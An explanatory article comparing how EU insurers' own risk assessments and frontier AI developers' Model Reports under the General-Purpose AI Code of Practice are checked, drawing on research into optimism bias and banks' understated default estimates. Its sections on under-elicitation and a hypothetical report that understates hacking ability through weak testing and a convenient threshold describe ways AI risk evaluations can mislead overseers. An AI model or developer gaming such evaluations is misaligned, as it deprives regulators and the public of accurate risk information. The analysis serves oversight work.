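# Checking a firm's assessment of its own risk: internal challenge in EU insurers and external evaluation under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

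## The two self-assessments and who checks them

EU law requires both insurers and developers of the most advanced AI models to assess their own risks. An insurer does so in an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA), a forward-looking judgement of the risks it faces and the capital it needs to withstand them, and sends the results to its national supervisor. AI developers do so mainly under the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). A developer that has signed the chapter (a Signatory) writes a Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report) explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable. It sends this report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models.

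In both cases, the firm assesses its own risks and benefits from finding them low. An insurer that finds its risks modest can pay out more capital or use it to write more business, and a developer that finds its model's risks acceptable can put the model on sale. Somebody else therefore has to check the assessment. The insurance regime gives this job mainly to staff and directors inside the insurer, while the AI regime gives it partly to outside testers.

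### What an insurer writes

Solvency II, the law that has governed EU insurers since January 2016, is formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009). Article 45 obliges every insurer and reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers) to carry out an ORSA covering at least the following:

1. Overall solvency needs: the capital and other means the insurer believes it needs, given its particular risks, the limits on risk-taking that its board has approved, and its business strategy.
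2. Continuous compliance: whether the insurer will keep meeting the legal capital requirements, and the rules on technical provisions (the money it sets aside for future claims), all the time and not just on reporting dates.
3. Deviation from standard assumptions: how far the insurer's risks differ from those that the calculation of its legal capital requirement takes for granted.

That legal requirement is the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), the capital that would cover an insurer's losses over the next year with a probability of 99.5%. Most insurers compute it with a standard formula, which applies the same stresses to everyone; some use an internal model that their supervisor has approved. The capital an insurer actually has, roughly its assets minus its liabilities, goes by the name of own funds. The solvency ratio divides one by the other:

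solvency ratio = eligible own funds ÷ SCR = €150 million ÷ €100 million = 150%

An insurer below 100% is in breach and owes its supervisor a recovery plan.

Suppose that this insurer sells nearly all its policies in one flood-prone valley, while the formula assumes a more spread-out business. Its managers conclude in the ORSA that they need €130 million. By their estimate the company has €20 million to spare, compared with €50 million under the formula. The official ratio stays at 150%, because under Article 45, which EIOPA (the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority) reproduces in its online rulebook, the ORSA "shall not serve to calculate a capital requirement". Only a few other provisions can change the SCR, including the supervisor's power to impose a capital add-on. An over-optimistic ORSA therefore does its damage indirectly, through the dividends a company pays and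 the business it takes on. EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment* state that insurers should use the results when they manage capital, plan the business and design products.

EIOPA leaves the method largely to the insurer because it regards the assessment as the company's own view of itself. The insurer should quantify its capital needs, describe how else it will manage its risks (including unquantifiable ones), look ahead over the medium or long term, and run stress tests where appropriate. To judge whether its risks deviate from the SCR's assumptions, an insurer may begin with a qualitative analysis, and if that suggests no significant deviation, it need not quantify the difference. This leaves room for optimism, because the insurer's own initial judgement can determine whether it does the calculation.

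An insurer must repeat the ORSA at least once a year, and without delay after a significant change in its risks. It keeps a written ORSA policy, a record of each assessment, an internal report and a report for the supervisor. EIOPA expects the board to steer the work and challenge the results, not just sign off a finished document.

### What an AI developer writes

The Code covers far fewer firms. It applies to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act defines as risk that is specific to capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models and that has a significant impact on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only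 5 to 15 providers would fall under these rules. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they also warned that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a Signatory first to identify the systemic risks of its model and analyse each of them. The Signatory then decides whether the risks are acceptable, and if they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must always include four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The analysis includes model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do.

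The Signatory makes the decision at the end, the acceptance determination, and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. For each of the four listed risks, it defines tiers of dangerous capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explains how it will use them. It also has to leave a safety margin for possible flaws in the assessment. One of the Code's examples is under-elicitation, where testing fails to bring out a model's full capabilities and so makes it look less dangerous than it is.

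The Model Report sets this reasoning down for the AI Office. Its core is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, together with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Around this the Signatory must supply:

- a description of the model, its expected uses and the principles it should follow;
- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
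- an account of the access and resources that internal and external testers received;
- the safeguards in place and their limitations;
- any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows;
- an outline of how it means to develop the model over the next six months.

The random samples are a sensible precaution, since a developer free to pick its own examples could pick flattering ones.

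A Signatory should give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security laws. A Signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report with the main justification. It must update the report when something materially undermines that justification. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed or a stronger one will replace it within a month. The Signatory must publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

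A Model Report differs from an ORSA in two ways that matter here. First, an ORSA covers whether the insurer will survive and be able to pay its policyholders, while a Model Report covers harm that a product may do to the world at large. Second, AI has no counterpart to the SCR. A supervisor can compare an ORSA with a capital figure that, for insurers on the standard formula, comes from outside the company. A Signatory may express a risk estimate as a single word, such as "moderate", using tiers it defined itself, so the AI Office has no standard number to compare it with.

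### Legal force and signatories

Solvency II is binding, and national supervisors enforce it. Although EIOPA's guidelines are not binding, supervisors and insurers must make every effort to follow them, and a supervisor that does not intend to comply must give reasons.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Providers can show compliance by following the Code, which is voluntary, or by other adequate means. The Code firmly commits its signatories to outside evaluation, but the Act does not clearly require it of other providers. The Act mentions independent external testing only in a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles), as an alternative to internal testing.

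The Commission promises Signatories less paperwork and says it will concentrate on whether they adhere to the Code, but signing does not give them legal immunity. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) adds that under the Act only harmonised standards, the technical norms that the EU publishes in its Official Journal, give a provider a presumption of conformity, so following a code of practice does not.

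For the first year, the AI Office treated Signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the obligations with fines. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists the Commission's other powers as requesting information, accessing models and ordering recalls. The Commission enforces the Act, not the Code, but a Signatory that departs from the Code can no longer rely on it as proof of compliance. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

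When the Code opened for signature in the summer of 2025, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list. The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many Model Reports the AI Office receives, because the Safety and Security chapter matters only to companies with a frontier model. Fastweb, an Italian telecoms operator, is on the list but probably has no such model.

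### The three lines, and where outsiders come in

Both regimes borrow from the three lines model, a common scheme for organising control inside a company that the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, has promoted. The first line is the people who run the business and take its risks, such as an underwriter who prices policies or a research head who trains models. The second line is the specialists who monitor those risks and question the first line's judgement, such as a risk management or compliance department. The third line, internal audit, examines whether the other two are doing their work properly and reports directly to the board, not through managers whose work it criticises. All three lines consist of company employees or contractors standing in for them.

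| Position | Insurer under Solvency II | Signatory under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Underwriting, investment and product staff | Heads of research or product, and the managers under them |
| Second line | Risk management, compliance and actuarial functions | An executive without responsibility for research or product, such as a chief risk officer |
| Third line | Internal audit function | A chief audit executive or similar, with an internal audit function "or equivalent" |
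| Oversight | The board | A board committee or another suitable independent body |

The two regimes differ more than the table shows. Solvency II requires every insurer to have the four control functions in the second and third rows, known as key functions. The Code requires a Signatory to define who is responsible for what, "as suitable" for its structure, and mentions internal audit only "if available". A Signatory that adopts the arrangement in the table, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have met this requirement, but other arrangements may also meet it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) relates these rules to good practice in other safety-critical industries, and concentrates on the division of responsibilities because that is where clarification is most needed. Internal audit at frontier AI companies seems to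 be at an early stage. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues for having one, and expects companies to learn from experience as they set theirs up.

The regimes differ on outside review. Article 45 and EIOPA's twenty guidelines neither require nor forbid an outside review of an insurer's ORSA. Insurers design their own process, so they can hire a consultant to give an opinion if they want one. National rules can require more, but even a demanding regime such as Ireland's may not require outside review. According to Redmond and Shaughnessy (2016), in *Solvency II*, the Irish central bank requires the head of an insurer's actuarial function to give the board an opinion on the ORSA's range of risks and the adequacy of its scenarios. The bank's peer review requirement, which limits how often an insurer may use the same reviewing actuary or firm, excludes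 this opinion. The same rules let all but the highest-impact insurers outsource the head of the actuarial function, so the "internal" challenger at many Irish companies may be a consultant.

The Code requires Signatories, with two exceptions, to have outside evaluators test the model in addition to running their own tests. These evaluators need not review the Model Report as a whole, and they have no vote on the acceptance determination. The Signatory only has to state in the report whether and how their input informed its decision. For the rest of the Signatory's risk management, the Code calls for external assurance "as appropriate".

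Both regimes therefore combine internal and external checks. An insurer must have its whole assessment challenged internally and may also have it reviewed externally. A Signatory must have one part of its evidence tested externally, and it also has internal control roles that it can largely shape for itself. In each case a public authority receives the result. If one regime produces more sober assessments, the reason may be any of these features or the SCR, which only insurers have.

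## Optimism bias and other reasons firms understate their own risk

A risk assessment can be too favourable for several reasons, and a check that corrects one may miss another. The insurer in the flood-prone valley, for example, has own funds of €150 million and estimates its capital needs at €130 million. Suppose its managers reached that estimate by assuming an underwriting profit (premiums minus claims and expenses) of €12 million next year, although the average over the past five years was €4 million. Profit absorbs losses before capital does, so the extra €8 million lowers the estimate by roughly the same amount. With the five-year average, the estimate would be about €138 million.

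Relying on the ORSA, the board pays a dividend of €15 million. The company then has €5 million to spare according to the managers' figures, but is €3 million short if the historical average is used. The official solvency ratio is a comfortable 135% whichever figure is used.

### Four causes of one favourable figure

The managers may simply have optimism bias, a systematic tendency to judge one's own risks or prospects more favourably than the evidence supports. Forecasters who are too pessimistic as often as they are too optimistic may be inaccurate, but they don't have this bias. The managers in the example have a plan for raising profits, picture each step of it going well and sincerely expect €12 million. The natural remedy is to compare their forecast with outside data, such as what happened to profits at other insurers that adopted similar plans.

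Motivated reasoning also ends in a sincere belief, but wanting a particular answer helps produce it. Managers whose bonuses depend on the dividend may look for reasons to exclude a bad year and accept a good year without question. Comparison data help less here, because people with a stake in the answer can usually find a reason their own case is different. A better remedy is to give the judgement to someone who gains nothing from a low figure. A later section describes experiments on auditors' incentives that test how much this matters.

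When understatement is deliberate, the managers believe that €4 million is realistic but write €12 million. When the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo blamed executives' bad forecasts largely on over-optimism, Flyvbjerg (2003) replied that they had underrated "the deliberate 'cooking' of forecasts to get ventures started". Teaching managers about bias doesn't help if they already know the right number. Verification could work, if a reviewer can see the underlying records, redo the calculation and challenge the managers when the two results differ.

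The remaining cause, measurement shortfall, can occur without bias or dishonesty. The insurer's five years of claims may simply not include a severe flood. For AI developers the main example is under-elicitation, where testing fails to bring out everything a model can do, so the model looks less dangerous than it is. If testers get a model to do something dangerous, they have proved that it can, but if they don't, they may only have failed to find the right method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly describes most AI risk evaluations as leaning towards underestimating worst-case risks.

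Developers know that tests can understate what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy of testing a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, with the best supporting software available. Even then, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The remedy is better testing, with more time, skill and access. Independence alone does not help, because an impartial evaluator with a weak test will also miss capabilities.

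The two regimes provide these remedies to different degrees. An insurer's actuaries can bring in comparison data and its internal auditors can inspect its records, but both groups work for the company, which benefits from a low risk estimate. Outside evaluators don't work for the AI developer and may have testing skills it lacks, but they depend on it for access. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted that organisations that evaluate themselves may be more lenient than outsiders but have better access to the relevant material.

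### The inside view and the outside view

Much of the evidence on sincere optimism comes from research on plans and deadlines. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) attributes over-optimistic forecasts to the "inside view", in which people predict from their plans and scenarios for the case at hand. In the "outside view", they predict from how similar cases turned out.

Their best-known example, which the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces, comes from a project that Kahneman joined in Israel to write a school curriculum on decision-making. In 1976, about a year into the work, every team member wrote down how long finishing a draft would take. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one member, an expert on curriculum development, how comparable teams had fared. The expert replied that about 40% had given up and the others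 had taken seven to ten years, and that this team was, if anything, slightly below average in resources. The team quietly dropped the subject, carried on and finished about eight years later.

Kahneman later cautioned in McKinsey Quarterly that the accuracy of the expert's forecast was "surely a fluke" and not evidence for the method. The team's behaviour is more instructive. The expert knew the relevant history all along but mentioned it only when Kahneman asked, and the others did nothing once they had heard it. An insurer's risk department could likewise have the right comparison data and no influence on the decision.

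*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) provides systematic evidence from five studies of university students. The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. In the first study, 37 students who were close to finishing a thesis predicted when they would submit it. On average they predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, excluding four who had still not finished two semesters later. When the students assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted 48.6 days, and fewer than half met even that date.

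The second study is relevant to any firm that knows a supervisor will read its report. Buehler and colleagues told some students that the study would check the accuracy of their predictions, and told others only that it was about student activities. Both groups were equally over-optimistic. But students faced no consequences for being wrong, so the result is weak evidence about checks that carry a penalty.

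In the third study, students thought aloud while making their predictions. Their plans for the task accounted for 71% of their thoughts, possible obstacles for 3% and past problems for 1%. The fourth study tried to correct this. Students who simply predicted when they would finish a computer assignment expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8. Recalling how earlier assignments had gone made almost no difference. The bias disappeared only when students also worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that might happen. This group predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. But the typical error was no smaller. The averages matched because students who were now too pessimistic offset those who were still too optimistic.

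In the last study, other students acted as outside observers. Each read about one person from the group that had made simple predictions, including that person's forecast and deadline. Some also saw the person's plans, some the person's record with similar work, and some both.

| | Average prediction | Actual time | Average error in either direction | Tasks finished within the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
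| Students doing the task | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Outside observers | 8.5 days | 6.8 days | 2.7 days | 66–71% |

The observers were too pessimistic, and their error was larger than the students' error in the optimistic direction, although the difference was not statistically significant. Better information explains only part of the observers' caution, since those who saw the plans but not the track record still predicted 8.0 days. Observers were also about four times as likely as the students to mention things that might go wrong.

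This is good evidence that outsiders are more cautious, but not that they are more accurate. Buehler and colleagues point out that whether caution is enough depends on the relative harm of the two kinds of error. If an insurer underestimates its capital needs, its policyholders may go unpaid, and if a developer underestimates a dangerous capability, strangers may suffer. Overestimates cost the firm money. A pessimistic outsider may therefore serve the public well without forecasting better than the firm, as long as the pessimism isn't so constant that the firm can dismiss every warning.

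The studies do not show how insurers or AI developers behave. The students predicted how long their own work would take, which they could partly control, rather than the size of a loss or the danger of a product. They worked alone, without actuarial data, committees or legal duties, and nobody paid the observers to please the people they were judging. *Backward planning* lists later studies that found the same underestimation in personal, academic and work-related tasks, so the basic effect is well supported, but applying it to risk reports is an inference.

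Planners have since turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting, which bases a forecast on the outcomes of comparable past projects. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005, and its first use in project management was for a tram line in Edinburgh. An insurer can do something similar for motor claims, because it sees thousands a year, but this is harder for a flood that comes once a century. An AI developer assessing a catastrophe that has never happened has no reference class.

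### When a low estimate saves money

Unlike students, who gain little from an optimistic forecast, banks can gain a great deal. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), a study of German banks, is the closest large-sample test of financial self-assessment. From 2007, an international agreement called Basel II let banks use their own models to set the capital they had to hold against loans. The main input was the bank's estimate of the probability that a borrower would default within the next year, and a lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

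Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 large ones chose this approach. They moved their loans over to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. For several years, therefore, these banks estimated default probabilities both for loans they had moved and for loans they had not, but the estimates determined capital only for the loans they had moved. Some companies had a loan of each kind, from different banks. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default, so their estimates should have been similar.

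For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower on loans where the estimates determined capital than on loans where they did not. Correcting a typical estimate by that much would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Actual defaults showed that the lower estimates were the wrong ones. In every year from 2008 to 2012, more borrowers defaulted than the banks had predicted on the loans where estimates set capital, while predictions for the other loans were about right or slightly too high. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have required another €34.7 billion of capital, an increase of 76% for the unsecured part of these loans. Most of the extra capital came from the loans that looked safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted an average default rate of 0.06%, and the actual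 rate was 0.53%.

Poor measurement does not explain this pattern well. The same banks estimated risk well on loans where the estimates did not affect their capital requirements, and the models that set capital were better at telling which borrowers would default. The understatement was also greatest where banks gained most from it, at those with little spare capital and on loans where a small cut in the estimate greatly reduced the capital required. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, 8.8% on average compared with 7.9%, which suggests that they knew the risk was higher than they reported.

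Behn and colleagues conclude that banks used their discretion to reduce their capital requirements, but they do not allege fraud and cannot rule out an innocent explanation. The bank most optimistic about a borrower is the most likely to win its business, so over-optimistic estimates could accumulate without anyone intending it. Deliberate or motivated understatement still fits the interest rates better.

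Supervisors had approved all these models, and the banks had to validate them every year. Behn and colleagues suggest that supervisors found the problem hard to see because they examined hundreds of models one at a time and had no data on the interest rates. The researchers could pool the loans of all 45 banks and compare the estimates with the interest rates, which the banks had no reason to distort. A reviewer who sees only one firm's documents has neither advantage.

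This evidence does not prove that insurers understate risk in their ORSAs. An insurer has a less direct incentive to report a low figure, because the ORSA does not feed into its legal capital requirement as the banks' default estimates did. Insurers that calculate their SCR with an internal model are a closer parallel. The study also compared incentives rather than reviewers, so it cannot show whether a stronger audit department or an outside evaluator would have caught the problem. The comparison with AI developers is weaker still, because they have no equivalent of an annual default rate that could expose a wrong finding. The nearest evidence is what outside evaluators such as METR have found in company risk reports, which a later section covers.

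Some evidence on insurers' internal models comes from Britain, which kept rules derived from Solvency II after it left the EU. Writing for the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's insurance supervisor, Curtis (2023) reported in *2023 Thematic review of expected underwriting profit allowed for in Internal Models* that general insurers were assuming ever higher underwriting profits. Curtis warned that this can lower the SCR without justification, often by more than the extra profit itself. At some insurers the risk function had noticed optimism in the business plan, but Curtis found little sign that the people validating the model had taken this into account. The concern has persisted, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the PRA planned closer contact this year with the insurers whose assumed and actual profits differ most.

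The PRA also found cases where insurers had treated past bad weather and other extreme events as one-offs without good reason. Similarly, students in the planning research who finished late rated the reasons they gave as more temporary and more specific to the task than students who finished on time rated theirs.

A gap between a firm's figure and an outside benchmark is only a reason to ask questions. In *How does the Prudential Regulation Authority check that insurance firms are ensuring…*, the Bank of England (2020) found that modelled capital requirements had risen much less than comparable measures between 2016 and 2018. It attributed most of the difference to real changes, such as insurers buying more reinsurance or dropping unprofitable business. It also found signs that some general insurers had weakened their models' assumptions about insurance risk, and raised this with them individually.

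### Where a favourable judgement can enter

An ORSA and a Model Report both depend on many choices, each of which can bias the result. The entries below are illustrations, not findings about particular firms.

| Point of entry | ORSA | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of scenarios | The stress tests include a flood and a market crash, but never both in the same year | The developer considers a lone amateur attacker, but not a skilled team |
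| Measurement | The claims records are too short to contain a severe event | The testers use weak tools or allow too few attempts |
| Assumptions | Profits will rise, and reinsurers will pay promptly | The safeguards will hold against determined users |
| Weighing of evidence | A bad year counts as a one-off, a good year as normal | The developer looks for flaws in alarming results, but not in reassuring ones |
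| Threshold for "acceptable" | The board sets risk limits that the existing business already meets | The developer defines a dangerous tier that begins just above the model's score |
| Disclosure | The board sees a central estimate without the range around it | The AI Office sees the scores, but too little about how the developer obtained them |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes several of these failures in AI evaluation, including tests that omit relevant abilities and tests of separate components that miss what the combined system can do. It adds that a firm may obtain an accurate result and let other priorities override it, a failure that no improvement in the document can prevent.

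NTIA cautions that pressure to open internal evaluations to outside scrutiny may make companies less rigorous in examining themselves. Stricter disclosure rules can have this effect because a company that must hand over whatever it finds has a reason to look less closely.

A hypothetical Model Report illustrates three of these points. Suppose a developer gives its model one attempt at each of 100 hacking tasks, and the model solves 20. The developer's dangerous tier starts at 40 solved tasks, so it reports that the model is well below the tier and that the risk is acceptable. But real attackers can try as often as they like, and with ten attempts per task the model would have solved 45. Every number in the report is correct, and the random samples that the Code requires would not reveal the problem, because they would show genuine attempts from a test that understated the model's abilities.

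An outside evaluator who repeated the developer's test would confirm the score of 20, while one who designed a more demanding test might find the score of 45. Neither could tell from the model alone whether the developer chose the threshold of 40 before or after seeing the first results. Someone would have to read the company's dated drafts and messages to find out, and an internal auditor can usually get these more easily than an outsider.

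## How an insurer's own functions challenge the ORSA

Solvency II does not specify which of the key functions should write the ORSA. Usually the risk management function coordinates the work, because the Directive treats the ORSA as part of the risk-management system that this function looks after. Practice varies in the details, but the work normally runs as follows:

1. The board approves an ORSA policy, which covers procedures, stress tests, data standards and timing.
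2. The risk function collects the business plan and other inputs, projects own funds and the SCR over the planning period, and drafts the report.
3. The actuarial function gives its view on technical provisions and on how the insurer models its risks.
4. The board questions the draft, asks for changes and approves the result.
5. The insurer tells the relevant staff the conclusions and sends its report to the supervisor within two weeks of finishing.
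6. Internal audit reviews the process when its own audit plan calls for it, which may be months later.

The compliance function, the fourth key function, can confirm that the report covers everything Article 45 requires, but it can add little on whether the numbers are realistic.

### An example: claims inflation

All the figures in this example are invented. A motor insurer's claims cost €120 million a year at today's prices. The cost of claims has recently risen by 5% a year, but the business plan assumes 3% because managers expect new contracts with repair garages to slow the increase. The ORSA uses the same 3% and projects that in three years the insurer will have own funds of €160 million and an SCR of €100 million, a solvency ratio of 160%. The board's own minimum is 150%.

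If inflation stays at 5%, claims will cost €2.4 million more than planned in the first year, €5.0 million more in the second and €7.8 million more in the third. Leaving tax aside and assuming that premiums do not change, the total of €15.2 million comes straight out of own funds. Larger claims also mean larger risks, which here add €5 million to the SCR:

(€160 million − €15.2 million) ÷ (€100 million + €5 million) = 138%

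| Claims inflation | Extra claims over three years | Own funds | SCR | Solvency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | none | €160.0 million | €100.0 million | 160% |
| 4% | €7.5 million | €152.5 million | €102.5 million | 149% |
| 5% | €15.2 million | €144.8 million | €105.0 million | 138% |

At 138%, the insurer still comfortably meets the legal requirement but is below its own limit of 150%. It would need another €12.7 million to get back to that limit, perhaps by paying a smaller dividend. The 3% inflation assumption may still be right, since the garage contracts may work. But the insurer falls below its limit if inflation exceeds about 3.9%, so the plan has to deliver more than half of the hoped-for improvement, starting in the first year.

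The insurer's actuaries already assume 5% when they calculate technical provisions, which cover policies the company has sold. The 3% applies to policies it has yet to sell.

### The risk function as author and critic

Under the Commission's Delegated Regulation 2015/35, which fills in the details of the Directive, every key function reports to the board, can approach any member of staff and has unrestricted access to the information it needs. EIOPA's *Guidelines on system of governance* add that other departments must tell the key functions about facts relevant to their work, and that the risk function should report potentially material risks to the board on its own initiative as well as on request. The motor insurer's head of risk can therefore see the business plan, the claims records and the actuaries' assumptions, and needs no special skill to notice that the plan uses 3% and the provisions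 use 5%.

The head of risk, however, is also writing the ORSA. When the business side proposes 3%, the risk function can question it freely. Once the risk function has built its own projection on 3% and circulated a draft, objecting to the figure means objecting to its own report. This is self-review, which means checking work one has produced or helped to produce. A conscientious head of risk may still object, but has already found reasons to accept the figure and knows that changing it now means redoing the projections shortly before a board meeting.

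Solvency II deals with this problem more firmly for internal models. Where an insurer uses one to calculate its SCR, the risk function is responsible for both designing and validating it, but the Delegated Regulation requires the people who validate the model to be free from the influence of those who develop and run it. The ORSA has no such rule, and EIOPA asks only for a general separation of duties. An insurer can have its finance department prepare the projections and its risk function criticise them, or it can give the two jobs to different people within the risk function. Both arrangements need enough staff, and a small insurer may have only one person in its risk function.

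The board may also depend on the head of risk, who wrote the ORSA, when it challenges the results. When EIOPA consulted on the ORSA guidelines, its advisory group of insurers and other stakeholders suggested that the board should challenge the results "with the support of the risk management function" (EIOPA, *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 11/008*, 2012). The guideline now in force does not contain those words, but a director who does not understand something in the ORSA will probably still ask the head of risk.

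### What the actuaries can object to

The actuarial function is better placed to object to the 3%, since it knows the claims data and usually isn't the ORSA's main author. Article 48 of the Directive requires it to coordinate the calculation of technical provisions, compare earlier estimates with what claims cost, and contribute to the risk modelling behind the SCR and the ORSA. It reports to the board in writing at least once a year. If experience differs materially from the best estimate (the expected cost of claims that underlies the provisions), EIOPA expects the actuaries to tell the board, investigate the causes and, where appropriate, propose new assumptions. The motor insurer's provisions came to use 5% through this process.

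The actuaries' formal part in the ORSA is narrower. The insurer should ask them whether it will keep complying with the rules on technical provisions, and what risks come from uncertainty in the calculation. EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015) explains that their answer must agree with their annual report. At the motor insurer, the two agree. The provisions use 5% and comply with the rules, so the actuaries can truthfully confirm compliance without mentioning the 3%.

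Actuaries must also give the board an opinion on the insurer's underwriting policy, and the Delegated Regulation requires this opinion to cover the effect of inflation and whether premiums will be sufficient to pay future claims. An actuary who sees prices based on 3% inflation should point out that they look too low. But this opinion is about pricing, and it may reach the board in a different document and at a different time of year from the ORSA. The directors could then be warned about premiums at one meeting and approve a projection based on those premiums at another.

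The actuarial function also faces the problem of self-review, because Article 48 makes it responsible both for coordinating the calculation of provisions and for ensuring the methods and assumptions are appropriate. The actuaries' opinion of the ORSA's projections is worth less as a check the more they helped to build them. *The Solvency II ORSA Process* (Lavelle, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2010), a paper for Irish actuaries, describes the profession as well placed "to perform or to validate" the quantitative work. That is fair, provided the same actuary doesn't do both. EIOPA tells insurers to address possible conflicts of interest if they give the actuarial function extra tasks, but lets them decide how.

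The actuarial profession wanted a larger role in the ORSA. In September 2010 its European association, the Groupe Consultatif, met the Committee of European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Supervisors (CEIOPS), EIOPA's predecessor, which was preparing the guidelines. According to the association's note of the meeting (Groupe Consultatif, 2010), it argued that actuaries were needed to safeguard the quality of the ORSA. It had in mind something like a due diligence of the insurer's own business, after which the actuarial function should at least "not be unhappy" with the result. Actuaries stood to gain from this, but having to give such an approval would have forced the motor insurer's actuaries to take a position on the 3%. EU rules require actuaries to contribute to the ORSA but not to approve it. Actuaries do have a professional standard for work on ORSAs, ESAP 3, and the association,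 now called the Actuarial Association of Europe, has published a non-binding note with practical examples of how to follow it.

### Internal audit

Internal audit has more protection from interference than any other function inside an insurer. Article 47 requires it to be objective and independent of operational functions. EIOPA's guidelines add that it should do no operational work, and that neither the board nor the other key functions should influence its findings in a way that impairs its impartiality. An auditor who never helped with the ORSA has no stake in the 3% figure, and someone who moves to internal audit from another department may not audit work they did there during the period under review.

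The auditor also has a detailed record to work from. EIOPA expects the record of each ORSA to list and justify the assumptions, to explain how the insurer assessed uncertainty in its data, and to be detailed enough for a qualified third party to evaluate the assessment. The European insurers' federation asked EIOPA to drop the third-party standard because of its cost. EIOPA refused, saying that a third party must be able to reproduce the ORSA, so the insurer could not be left to decide the level of detail. With this record, an auditor can trace the 3% back to the business plan, see who accepted it and why, and compare it with five years of claims.

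It is less certain that the auditor will do so. Internal auditors choose their subjects by risk and have to cover all significant activities "within a reasonable period of time", which does not mean every year. If they reach the ORSA in the autumn and the board approved it in the spring, the insurer may already have paid the dividend. They may also check only the process. An auditor with a checklist would be satisfied that the ORSA contains an inflation assumption, that a written justification exists (the garage contracts) and that the board approved both. To say that the justification is weak, the auditor needs some actuarial knowledge and the confidence to disagree with specialists.

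If internal audit objects, the board decides what to do, and the auditors cannot change the ORSA themselves. They can follow up on the objection, because EIOPA has them propose a deadline for fixing each shortcoming and report on whether the insurer has acted on earlier recommendations. The insurer's audit policy may set out what the head of internal audit must do inside the company before going to the supervisor.

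### The board

EIOPA's guidelines set out how it expects the board to challenge the ORSA. Article 45 does not mention the board, though the Directive makes it responsible for the insurer's compliance in general. EIOPA wants the board to question which risks the insurer has identified, how it has assessed them, and whether the assumptions behind the SCR suit its business. The board then approves the capital plan, which should include alternatives in case things go unexpectedly badly.

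The mutual insurers' association AMICE proposed replacing "challenge" with "monitor" in the description of what the insurer must record, but EIOPA kept "challenge". When the consultancy Deloitte asked what a record of the challenge process should contain, EIOPA answered that it should show what the board had done, what had changed as a result, and why. Minutes showing that the directors asked for a second projection at 5%, and then cut the dividend, are evidence of challenge. If the minutes only note a discussion followed by approval, a reader can't tell whether the directors questioned the assessment.

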